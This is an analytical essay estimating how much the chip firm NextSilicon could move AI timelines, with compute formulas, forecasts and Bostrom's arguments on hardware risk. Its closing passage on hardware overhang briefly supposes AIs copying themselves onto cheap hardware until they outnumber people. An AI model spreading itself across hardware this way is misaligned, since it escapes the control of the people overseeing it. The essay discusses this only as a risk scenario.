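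The formula also puts a rough limit on how much any chip designer can shift timelines through price-performance. If AI chips stopped improving for a year while everything else went on as before, developers would lose a factor of 1.49 in computing power. At G = 24, that would delay a milestone by 46 days. A single firm whose chips few AI developers use can hardly account for more than a small fraction of that delay.

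But growth may not be steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, examines OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting a fixed set of text from the company's own code. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital notes that measures of the models' abilities did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree on why.

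METR has also estimated that Anthropic's AI progress is now about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the speed of progress means squaring G, from 24 to 576. At that speed, one percent more compute would save only about 14 hours.

### A batch of chips and a lasting gain

The fraction e has to be the company's share of effective compute near the milestone, which may be much smaller than its share when it sells the chips. Suppose a company sells one batch of chips that adds 1% to AI compute and then closes. If total AI compute quadruples every year, the batch is 0.25% of the total a year later and 0.06% the year after that. Its effect on a milestone falls from 1.1 days to 7 hours, and then to less than 2 hours. To keep a constant share, the company would have to quadruple its output each year.

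The effect of a better algorithm doesn't shrink in this way. If it cuts the computing power needed for all training by 1%, it still does so after the total has quadrupled, so it saves 1.1 days whenever the milestone comes. But this assumes that nobody else would have found it. If another team would have published the same algorithm a year later, finding it first affects the date only if the milestone falls within that year. If the milestone is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, the chance of that is 5%, and the expected saving falls from 1.1 days to less than an hour and a half.

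A change in the growth rate itself has a larger effect. If chip designers raised the yearly gain in price-performance from 49% to 50.5%, G would rise by 1%, from 24 to 24.24. That would save about 1.1 days for every year until the milestone, or 11 days if the milestone is ten years away and 23 days if it is twenty. New design tools, or a rival strong enough to make Nvidia permanently more competitive, might do this. NextSilicon seems unlikely to do it by selling a few thousand chips to laboratories.

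### Estimating e for NextSilicon

For a chip company, e depends on how much it sells, how much of that runs AI, what happens to other companies' chips as a result, and whether the product succeeds at all:

expected e = p × s × (u − d)

Here s is the company's output as a share of AI compute, and u is the fraction of its chips that run AI. The term d is the AI compute lost elsewhere per chip sold, because the company's chips compete for memory and factory space. It falls, and can turn negative, when laboratories buy the company's chips instead of GPUs. The last term, p, is the probability that the product reaches the assumed sales.

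Analysts often count AI compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. Epoch AI reports in its *Data Insights* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom would ship 8 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia and others sell many more, so we assume that the world adds 24 million a year.

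NextSilicon has not published its output, so the estimates below have to assume its sales too. They also assume that a two-die Maverick-2 module is worth one H100 for AI. The module can read memory about one and a half times as fast as an H100 but is probably far slower at training.

For the low case, d comes from Spectra, the Sandia test machine. Its 128 modules take at most a net 53 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs away from AI, or about 0.4 per module. A B300 does roughly two and a half times as much low-precision arithmetic as an H100, so AI loses about one H100 per module. The middle case assumes that the GPUs laboratories don't buy offset these losses. In the high case, most modules go to AI companies, so laboratories free up few GPUs, but factories have had time to make more memory.

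| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules sold per year (assumed) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| s: share of new AI compute (from the assumptions above) | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| u: fraction that runs AI (assumed) | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| d: H100s lost elsewhere per module (assumed) | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| e if sales reach this level | −0.004% | +0.008% | +0.2% |
| Effect at G = 24 | 7 minutes later | 14 minutes earlier | 6 hours earlier |
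| Effect at G = 4.75 | 13 minutes later | 28 minutes earlier | 12 hours earlier |
| p: chance of selling at least this many (assumed) | 90% | 30% | 10% |

The effects are estimated by assuming that NextSilicon's sales grow as fast as the AI chip market until the milestone arrives. If sales grow more slowly, its share shrinks and so does the effect.

The guessed chances are 10% for almost no sales, 60% for the low case, 20% for the middle case and 10% for the high case. At G = 24, the expected effect is to bring AI timelines forward by about half an hour. Nearly all of that comes from the high case, in which NextSilicon has in practice become an AI chip company. The most likely outcome is a delay of a few minutes.

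The probabilities are the weakest part of this estimate. Raising the chance of the high case from 10% to 30% would roughly triple the estimate, and there is no good evidence against doing so. But getting from half an hour to a month would take very strange assumptions, because NextSilicon would have to supply about 30% as much AI compute as everyone else combined.

The same formula applies to the other routes. TSMC's practice making Spectra's chips lowered the cost of its 5-nanometre wafers by about 0.00007%. Even if wafers were the entire cost of AI, that would bring AI timelines forward by only about 7 seconds. The effect of shared knowledge is harder to bound. If NextSilicon had one idea that made all AI training 1% cheaper, and nobody else would have had it in time, it would save nearly five times as much time as the high estimate for the company's chips. But most of its engineers' ideas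 concern dataflow compilers and would save AI developers nothing.

### Research on algorithms also uses compute

The calculation so far treats compute and algorithms as separate factors. But researchers test most new training methods by training models with them, so extra compute can also lead to better algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its research and training compute in the previous year on experiments and unreleased models, rather than on the final training of the models it released.

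If better algorithms came from compute alone, with no delay, and compute grew fourfold a year, 1% more compute would move the whole field ahead by ln(1.01) / ln(4) years, or 2.6 days instead of 1.1. This is close to an upper limit for the main case, since algorithms also depend on people, and experiments take months to affect a finished model. A milestone only a year away would probably arrive little more than 1.1 days sooner.

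Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate because some methods work better at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small experiments and published results, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seems to have come from methods whose advantage grows with compute, above all the *transformer*, the design behind most language models. Without larger training runs, the transformer would have been a much smaller improvement.

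Davidson uses invented numbers to show how a gain from extra compute can be mistaken for a gain from better algorithms. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, using newer methods. With the old methods, it would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so it credits the new methods with a 3.3-fold gain. But if it had trained a model with the new methods and only 10^25 operations, it could have matched that model using the old methods and 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a 2.5-fold gain. The rest of the apparent gain from algorithms was due to the extra compute.

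In this example, tripling compute quadrupled effective compute, from 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26. Each 1% increase in compute therefore raised effective compute by about 1.26%, which would increase the time saved from 1.1 days to 1.4. Davidson suspects that companies' own estimates are only slightly distorted, because they probably compare their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much.

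How much hardware matters for research also depends on whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, people and compute could easily replace each other. When they accounted for useful experiments getting larger as frontier models do, they found that research needs both, so a shortage of either slows it down. Data on four companies over ten years is too limited to show which model is right.

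The question matters more now that AI does some of the research. If AI systems doing research need few experiments, progress could continue with little new hardware, and a chip company would have little effect on timelines. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI's work on algorithms to speed up progress even without much larger training runs, though he still considers compute essential to research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If large experiments remain necessary, millions of AI systems would compete for the same chips to do research, and each extra chip could become more valuable than it is today.

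In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker studied what happens if compute grows more slowly. An AI model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate. In their forecasting model, algorithmic progress depends on compute, so the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute. With the slower growth implied by OpenAI's projections, AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than the existing trend suggests.

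A seven-year delay shows how much compute growth might matter, but the model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more hardware. That assumption looks weaker after METR's estimate for Anthropic, because METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had also expected a slowdown. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*. Leaving aside AI's help with research, they expected progress to slow further as training compute and the number of researchers grew more slowly. By November, they thought AI's help had outweighed everything else.

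### Chips that arrive too late

A chip that goes on sale in 2028 can't hasten a milestone that AI reaches in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to reach the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone by then, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

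If they are right, NextSilicon's Arbel processors, due in early 2028, will be too late to affect either date. Maverick-2 is already on sale, but the chips in any large order placed now would take months to make, install and get working.

The delay is longer for a new employee than for a finished chip. NextSilicon was founded in 2018 and took about six years to unveil Maverick-2. An engineer who joined in 2022, when Cale's friends were considering it, could have helped finish that chip. Someone who joins in December 2026 will mostly work on products for 2028 and later.

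Other forecasters expect to wait much longer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

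The institute's milestone differs from the superhuman AI researcher, since AI could take over AI research years before it outperforms lawyers and accountants. It is much closer to the AI Futures Project's other milestone, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, which is if anything harder to reach. The wording of the questions therefore can't explain most of the twenty-year gap. Timing may explain some of it, because the institute ran its survey before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic.

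Other forecasts fall in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which would give a chip released in 2028 about two years to have an effect.

If the milestone is as likely as not to come before a new chip does, the chip's expected effect is halved. But later dates also imply slower growth in computing power, so each chip would move the timeline more. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and that rate is quadrupling annually. At this pace, its spending would exceed the output of the world economy in about six years. A forecast of 2047 or 2050 must therefore assume that this growth slows long before then.

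If spending stopped growing, G would be about 2.85, as in the table of growth rates, and NextSilicon's high case would save 17 hours instead of 6. Halving that to account for the chance of arriving too late leaves about 9 hours. This is still more than the original estimate, but it requires NextSilicon to keep its share of AI compute for twenty years, which few chip companies have done in any market.

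All of these effects are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That change of about a year and a half is more than 2,000 times the effect of NextSilicon's high case at G = 24, so no one could check the company's effect by watching when AGI arrives.

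### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that reaching a milestone depends only on effective compute. Some milestones may require a new idea, in which case more chips help only as much as they help someone find it.

Models that reason at length before answering are a recent example. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The improvement came from *reinforcement learning*, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure pretraining on different data and Anthropic tested the models under varying conditions, so small differences mean little. Still, a new training method produced gains that better pretraining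 had not. These can be described afterwards as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, but a smooth growth rate would not have predicted when they came.

Developers may also be shorter of electricity or data than of chips. If a developer has enough electricity for 100,000 chips and already owns 110,000, another thousand would add nothing to its compute. A chip that did the same work with half the electricity would be extremely valuable to it, even at a high price. NextSilicon says Maverick-2 does this for some simulations, though it has published nothing similar for AI. If good data is the limit instead, a chip maker can do little to help. Data could matter a lot, since Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than three times as much to efficiency as better model designs.

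The formula also fails for a new type of chip, because it treats all arithmetic operations as interchangeable. By Epoch AI's measures, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so an estimate that counted only operations would have understated that growth. Counting a Maverick-2 module as one H100 could likewise greatly overstate or understate its usefulness for AI. Hooker's argument also allows for a chip that makes some neglected alternative to neural networks practical. Such a chip might lower the threshold itself, which would make its share of existing AI compute irrelevant.

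Finally, developers may decide not to use all the compute they have. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI labs adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan also wants to work on shared measures, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on text prediction. While such a limit held, the date of the next milestone would depend on progress in safety research, and extra chips would not bring it closer.

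## What can be judged about a secretive firm

The estimate that NextSilicon brings AI timelines forward by about half an hour relies on guesses about how many chips the company sells and how many of them run AI. To do better than guess, an outsider would want to know:

- what work the company designs its chips for
- which number formats they handle fastest (FP64 for simulation, or the 4- to 16-bit formats that suit AI)
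- how many chips it sells
- who buys them
- what it plans to make next

A company in stealth mode rarely hides its intended market completely, because it has to attract staff, investors and early customers. It can more easily keep its number formats, sales and later products secret. Even after leaving stealth, a private company doesn't have to publish its sales or plans.

### Clues from outside the company

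Patents give the most technical detail. The European Patent Office's *Directed and Interconnected Grid Dataflow Architecture* (2020) shows that NextSilicon first filed for a patent on its basic design in September 2017 and that the US application became public in March 2019. The abstract describes a grid of logical elements that can hold a "compute graph", a map of a program's operations. Trea's *Elad RAZ* lists seven US patents by NextSilicon's chief executive and his colleagues that had been granted by early April 2022. Anyone who looked them up that spring could have worked out that the company was building a reconfigurable dataflow chip.

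Working out what the chip was for would have been much harder. The abstracts in Justia's *Patents by Inventor Elad RAZ*, most from later patents, cover subjects such as caches, memory allocation and switching between tasks, and none mentions a market. Several AI chip companies also use dataflow designs. Patents appear late, too. NextSilicon applied in July 2022 to patent a way of running tasks near the memory they use, but the application didn't become public until January 2024. An applicant who files only in the United States can ask the patent office to keep an application secret until it grants the patent, so a firm with no public AI patents may still be working on AI.

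Job advertisements show which skills a company lacks. If it wants people who know Fortran, the language of many old simulation programs, it probably has simulation customers. If it wants people who know PyTorch, it is at least looking at AI. But a dataflow company mostly needs chip designers and compiler engineers, whichever market it has in mind. In 2021 NextSilicon was hiring hardware and software engineers in four Israeli cities, including Yokneam, where Mellanox had its headquarters. The locations suggest where the company hoped to find staff, but they don't show what those staff would build.

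The founders' careers support a similar conclusion. Raz had been director of software at Mellanox, and his co-founder Ilan Tayari describes his background as mostly software in an interview with Cutress in *Beyond the Instruction Stream*. From these facts, a reader might have correctly predicted a supercomputer company that relied on unusual software, but a new networking company would have been just as reasonable a guess.

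Funding is better evidence of whether a company will survive than of what it will make. Raz told Globes that developing a chip costs at least $120–150 million, and NextSilicon had raised more than $200 million by June 2021, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Investors could have accepted that valuation without betting on AI. If HPC chips were a $3 billion market and NextSilicon won a tenth of it, the company would have $300 million in revenue, and a valuation of five times revenue would not be strange for a growing chip company.

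Government contracts can identify a customer, the programs it wants to run and the number of chips it is buying. Private buyers usually announce nothing, so these records can make a company look more dependent on governments than it is. The records may also come late. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia partners with NextSilicon and Penguin Solutions*, from May 2024, announced a partnership that had already lasted more than three years. In it, James Laros, who leads Sandia's programme for testing unusual computers, said that NextSilicon's focus on HPC was an important reason for choosing it. His statement is good evidence about the product because Sandia had worked with the company long enough to judge it.

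Grants need more caution, since applicants describe their work in whatever terms the funder likes. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *NextSilicon to establish an R&D Lab to support computational applications AI* (2023), the authority chose NextSilicon to lead a group of four companies in setting up the laboratory and offered up to 30 million shekels for it, as part of Israel's national AI programme. The plan was to fill the laboratory with equipment from leading suppliers and let start-ups and researchers use it. Running such a laboratory would be a small direct contribution to AI, but it is little evidence that NextSilicon's own chip was secretly meant for AI.

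### What was public in 2022

The commenter behind the 40-to-one guess had checked only the company's website, but a search of the Israeli press would have turned up more. Orbach (2021) reported in *Chip startup NextSilicon announces its arrival with over $200 million in funding* that the company had 150 employees, worked with some of the world's largest computing centres and wanted to speed up supercomputers for work such as molecular simulation and DNA sequencing. Its revenue was believed to be in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Raz said the funding would last five years and three generations of chips.

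Sandia's documents would probably have been less help. The partnership had begun by early 2021, but Orbach didn't name the computing centres, and Sandia's announcement was still about two years away. The company also had a first chip, Maverick-1, that few outsiders knew about. Calcalist's *NextSilicon takes on Nvidia with Maverick-2 chip* dates the first chip's launch to about 2022, and Globes reports that universities, research institutes and US agencies bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of it to test the idea.

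NextSilicon's secrecy ended gradually. Paulick's slides for a supercomputing forum in April 2024, *A Glance at NextSilicon* (2024), advertised a chip "DESIGNED for HPC workloads" with "No compromise in FP64 performance". One slide is marked confidential and has a 2022 copyright notice, so the company may have been showing this material privately while people on LessWrong were guessing. When NextSilicon formally left stealth in October 2024, insideHPC's *Move Over Von Neumann?* (2024) noted that the company had been talking about the concept for years.

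The Next Platform's *HPC Gets A Reconfigurable Dataflow Engine To Take On CPUs And GPUs* reports that even at the launch, NextSilicon would not give the chip's peak speeds or identify its small conventional cores. The company released test results and more of the design in October 2025. Four months later, Hackaday's *NextSilicon’s Maverick-2* (2026) still complained that outsiders had little to go by except public claims and publicity material.

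Some early figures also changed. The launch specifications listed Maverick-2's power draw as 300 watts with one die and 600 with two, but by late 2025 the limits were 400 and 750. An outsider who had relied on the first figures would have overestimated the chip's efficiency.

| | Public in 2022 | Public by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Supercomputing, mainly for science | Supercomputing first, with AI as a second market |
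| Design | A reconfigurable dataflow grid | The same, with specifications and some test results |
| Number formats | Unknown | Strong FP64, but little on low-precision speed |
| Customers | Large computing centres, unnamed | Sandia, Los Alamos and "dozens" of sites, mostly unnamed |
| Sales | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year | Early Maverick-2 orders worth tens of millions of dollars |
| Later products | Three generations of chips, purpose unstated | Arbel processors for AI and HPC in 2028, and a Maverick-3 |

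The sales figures are vague but useful. If a Maverick-2 module costs $30,000, roughly the price of an Nvidia H100, $30 million of orders would amount to 1,000 modules. That matches the low case in the estimate of NextSilicon's effect on timelines, where the chips delay AI by a few minutes.

### Which judgements held up

Cale described NextSilicon in one line as making supercomputer chips that it had not optimised for neural networks, and this was right about the chip the company was developing. NextSilicon is serious enough about simulation to let weapons laboratories shape its next chip. Sandia accepted Spectra in May 2026 and wants to find out how well it handles fluid dynamics and other work on the safety of nuclear weapons. According to ServerNews, the Los Alamos trial lets the laboratory's staff adapt their programs, find faults and influence the design of later chips.

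The "rather indirect" verdict has also held up for Maverick-2. The disclosures can't confirm the guess of 40 to one because they contain nothing about the harm an AI researcher does.

The assumption that NextSilicon would stay the kind of company it was in 2022 has not held up. Nobody in the thread stated it, but lc's ranking and the 40-to-one guess both needed it to be useful to someone taking a job for several years. Raz told Globes in November 2024 that the company was preparing to enter the AI server market in 2026 with a chip "three times better than Nvidia's" for both training and running models. No such chip seems to have appeared, but someone who joined in 2022 because the company had nothing to do with AI would have had reason to reconsider after two years.

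### Was the turn towards AI real?

At first the change was mostly in the marketing. In the press release that ended its stealth period, NextSilicon (2024) called itself a pioneer in HPC and offered Maverick-2 for HPC, AI and vector databases (which search for items with similar meanings), but support for AI frameworks was only planned. At the same time, Raz told The Next Platform that NextSilicon was "an HPC-first company" that would make chips suitable for AI in the long run. The analyst Peddie also wrote in *NextSilicon’s dataflow processor reconfigures itself* that the company was not targeting AI training or inference (running trained models) at the time.

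A year later the chip was the same, but NextSilicon called itself "a leader in next-generation computing solutions for AI and high-performance computing". It now named AI first, although it presented the test results in the release as HPC benchmarks. Nellis, reporting the announcement for Reuters, described Maverick-2 as a chip for precise scientific work such as modelling nuclear weapons.

Tayari was franker in his interview with Cutress in November 2025. He said the company had made "an HPC chip" and was looking into how to do AI with it. He said a chip designed only for language models, with no FP64 hardware, would run them more efficiently "no matter what you do". NextSilicon had started with HPC, he explained, because the market was big enough to bring the technology to maturity and its customers were skilled and patient enough to put up with bugs and give useful feedback. He put the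 AI market at three or four orders of magnitude larger than the HPC market.

This explanation matters more than the slogans. If HPC was a good place to refine a technology that could later be sold elsewhere, the firm was always likely to move towards AI once the chip worked. But Tayari was speaking during an AI boom and may have made the original plan sound more far-sighted than it was.

NextSilicon's shift toward AI now extends to its plans for Arbel, a processor core. In October 2025 the company presented Arbel only as a test chip, but by June 2026 it was planning to sell processors based on it for both AI and HPC. So far, this AI hardware is only planned. Accounts of Arbel's origins differ, but ServerNews' *NextSilicon готовит 128-ядерные серверные RISC-V-процессоры для ИИ и НРС* (2026) reports that the company first intended it as the host processor for Maverick-3, a future accelerator.

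Executives' statements also depend on the questions they are asked. When Globes suggested to Raz that he had chosen a niche market, he replied that HPC generated $50 billion a year, $20 billion of it from chips. A year later, Tayari called it "a very small niche market" of a few billion. They may have been counting different things, but a reader who saw only one interview could misjudge the size of the company's incentives several-fold.

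### Reasoning from similar companies

Someone who knows little about a company can start with what happened to others like it. Six chip or computer companies that began outside AI are roughly comparable to NextSilicon:

- SiCortex, which built low-power supercomputers, closed in 2009.
- ClearSpeed made accelerators for scientific calculation and faded at about the same time.
- Convey, whose computers used reprogrammable chips, sold itself to the memory maker Micron in 2015.
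- PEZY, a Japanese company, has gone on designing supercomputer chips for a small market.
- Wave Computing turned its dataflow design towards AI and went bankrupt in 2020.
- Maxeler sold dataflow systems to banks and oil companies until Groq, an AI chip company, bought it in 2022.

Two of the six faded or closed without leaving HPC, two kept to specialist work while they were independent, and two moved into AI, where one failed. Six hand-picked companies can't give reliable frequencies, and the list leaves out start-ups that vanished before anyone had heard of them. A cautious outsider in 2022 might therefore have given NextSilicon a 50% chance of failing, a 30% chance of staying in HPC and a 20% chance of moving into AI.

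The next step is to adjust these chances for what is known about the company. Suppose that at NextSilicon's age, 80% of the companies that will fail or stay in HPC are silent about their product, compared with 90% of those that will move into AI. The chance that a silent company will move into AI is then

0.20 × 0.90 / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.18 / 0.82 = 22%

The silence raised the chance by only two percentage points, because most of the other companies would have been silent too. If only 10% of them had been silent, the chance would have risen to 69%. So a stealth notice is a poor reason for suspicion in an industry where start-ups routinely post one.

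Other evidence can matter more. Suppose a company that will survive is twice as likely to raise $200 million as one that will fail, and a company that will move into AI is half as likely as the others to tell journalists that it is building for supercomputers. With these invented likelihoods, the chances change as follows:

| | Fails | Stays in HPC | Moves into AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 30% | 20% |
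| After the silence | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| After the funding | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| After the stated focus on supercomputers | 38% | 45% | 17% |

All the public evidence together would have lowered the estimated chance of a turn to AI from 20% to 17%. It mostly raised the estimated chance that the company would survive. The table's estimates are also a little too confident, because they treat the funding and the stated focus as independent evidence when both came from the same newspaper article.

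The starting point was a bigger problem, because the six companies made their choices before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when there was far less money in AI chips. Raz told Globes that investment in new chip companies had dried up in 2023, yet NextSilicon raised another $100 million over the year before its launch, according to Calcalist. A chip start-up that needed customers and capital in 2024 had much stronger reasons to mention AI than Convey or ClearSpeed had. An outsider who foresaw the AI boom in 2022 could have predicted NextSilicon's future better than one who studied its patents.

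### What secrecy keeps from other inventors

Secrecy also changes the effect the outsider is trying to estimate, because other companies can't learn from what they don't see. Daniel Gross studied an extreme case in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, many of them in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war.

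Gross compared inventions under secrecy orders with similar ones not under orders, and studied how companies behaved after receiving orders. Later inventors built on the secret inventions less, and took longer to do so. The companies shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the orders made it harder to turn inventions into products. The programme seems to have achieved its purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

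Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu examined the opposite change in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023). The United States used to publish patents only when it granted them. Under a law passed in 1999, it began to publish most applications 18 months after filing, which made the typical invention public about two years earlier. Citations might have been rising for other reasons, so Hegde and colleagues compared US patents with European patents on the same inventions. The European rules had not changed.

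After the law took effect, the US patents were cited more often and sooner. Very similar patents came to overlap less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies were wasting less effort on duplicate inventions. Hegde and colleagues measured how much a company stood to learn from the change by how long patents in its fields had typically taken to be granted. Companies with delays one standard deviation longer raised their spending on research and development by about 4%.

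Both studies suggest that NextSilicon's years in stealth made its knowledge less useful to AI developers. The effect was probably much smaller than in Gross's case, since competitors could still read the company's patent applications as they were published. NextSilicon held back its compiler, its test results and its experience of what had failed. These might have been more useful than the patents, but mainly to a rival that also made dataflow chips.

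Secrecy can make a firm's effect on AI timelines both smaller and harder to measure. As a rough example, an idea that cut the cost of all AI training by 1% would bring a milestone forward by about 1.1 days. If there is a one-in-100 chance that NextSilicon has such an idea and that AI developers would otherwise not have it in time, publishing everything would bring the milestone forward by an expected 16 minutes. If secrecy leaves developers only a one-in-four chance of learning of the idea in time, the expected gain falls to 4 minutes. But outsiders who can't inspect the compiler also can't tell whether one in 100 was a sensible guess. If the true figure could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 10, the expected gain under secrecy could be anywhere from 24 seconds to 40 minutes.

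Secrecy does not reduce the company's effects on shared supplies. A Maverick-2 module uses the same amount of high-bandwidth memory whether or not outsiders know it exists.

### What a job applicant can ask

The people Cale asked about NextSilicon on LessWrong had very little information. His friends who were considering jobs there could learn more, because a company that wants to hire an engineer has to describe the work, though perhaps only after the engineer signs a confidentiality agreement. Employees can learn still more, including which programs the designers test and what the next chip is for. But they usually can't publish what they know, and they may not know whether the board is discussing a sale to an AI company.

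In *Will working here advance AGI?*, lc advised people considering AI labs to ask simple questions to find out which jobs were really alignment work. The same approach should work for a chip company. "Are you an AI company?" is a poor question, because a recruiter can adjust the answer to suit the applicant. Questions about where the company spends its money and its engineers' time are harder to answer with a slogan:

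- Which programs do the designers use to decide whether a new version of the chip is better?
- How much of the next chip's area will go to FP64, and how much to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic?
- What share of current orders comes from AI developers, and what share does the company expect in three years?
- How many people work on support for AI frameworks?
- Could an employee decline to move to an AI project?
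- What does the company publish, and which parts of its software does it share?

An applicant may not get all the answers, and a promise about future projects means little if the company changes owners. A refusal to answer is weak evidence, for the same reason a stealth notice is. By 2022, Raz had told the press about three generations of chips. Maverick-1 was an experiment and Maverick-2 was for supercomputers, so the most useful question Cale's friends could have asked that year was probably what the third one was for.

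## Whether faster hardware progress makes AI more dangerous

An earlier arrival of AGI is worse only if people would have used the extra time to reduce the risk, and if that reduction is worth more than the benefits of having AGI sooner. Cale's friends wanted to avoid bringing AGI forward because they assumed an earlier arrival would be worse, but the danger of AGI isn't enough to show that. If AGI had a fixed one-in-ten chance of killing everyone whenever it came, a delay would postpone any disaster without making it less likely, and people would go without AGI's benefits in the meantime.

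Faster hardware could also be dangerous without changing the date much, by making the last stage of AI's development more sudden.

### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument against faster hardware in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI far more capable than people. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, he argues that cheaper computing brings such AI sooner, which leaves less time to solve the *control problem*, his term for alignment.

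More computing power also lets developers succeed with less understanding. Suppose one in a trillion candidate programs can do some task. A computer that tests a thousand candidates a second needs about 32 years to find one that works, so the developer has to think about how the task works. At a million a second, the search takes about 12 days, and the developer ends up with a program that nobody designed and perhaps nobody can explain. Much of this worry has already come true, since developers train neural networks instead of writing out their rules. Extra hardware therefore probably adds less harm of this kind than it would have in 2014.

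Bostrom's remaining worry was that plentiful hardware would make the transition to superintelligence faster. People would have less time to respond and less chance of limiting the hardware an AI could access. Small projects, which he expected to care less about safety, could also compete with large ones. He saw one advantage in a fast transition. It would make a *singleton* more likely, meaning a single power able to settle the world's major disputes, though many people would count that as another danger.

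He also considered how hardware had helped AI safety. It made possible the internet, where much of the early thinking about AI risk took place. But he thought existing computers were probably good enough for that purpose. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the guide, replied that people in the 1960s could have said the same about their computers and been wrong.

Her larger objection is that waiting has its own dangers. Bostrom distinguishes a *state risk*, which grows with the time spent in a situation, from a *step risk*, which comes with a single transition. Nuclear war is a state risk. If its chance is 0.1% a year, a 20-year delay to AGI adds about two percentage points of nuclear risk, and the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the step risk from AGI by more than that. Bostrom judged the state risks comparatively low.

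Kenzi Amodei doubted this because astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have found no sign of a civilisation around any of them. Something seems to stop nearly all civilisations from spreading through space. AI is a poor candidate for that obstacle, because an AI that killed its makers and colonised the galaxy would be as visible as they would have been, so she gave more weight to dangers that come before AI. Readers answered that an AI could destroy its makers and then never spread through space. The argument also depends on disputed reasoning about whether humanity has already passed the obstacle, so it seems a weak reason to hurry.

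### Differential technological development

Bostrom advises changing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up the ones that protect against them. He calls this *differential technological development*.

For example, suppose AGI is eight years away and the methods to control it are ten years away. Doubling the speed of all research would bring AGI in four years and the methods in five, so AGI would still come first. Speeding up only the safety research by 30% would produce the methods in 7.7 years, shortly before AGI.

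Computing hardware is hard to classify on this scheme because it is used for both AI capabilities and protection. Alignment researchers train and examine models on the same GPUs as everyone else. A simulation chip might also help people design vaccines or forecast storms, which would lower other risks, though the best-known buyers of Maverick-2 are nuclear weapons laboratories. Under Bostrom's principle, faster chips are objectionable only if they help AI capabilities more than they help protection. That seems likely for chips in general, because AI companies use much more computing for capabilities than for safety, but it is less clear for a chip that rarely runs AI.

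### Hardware overhang

A *hardware overhang* is a stock of computing power large enough for AI to advance abruptly once developers have better algorithms or permission to use the hardware. In *Why we need friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) describe the classic case, in which computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves extremely hard to write. Once someone writes it, AIs can copy themselves onto all the cheap hardware and soon outnumber people.

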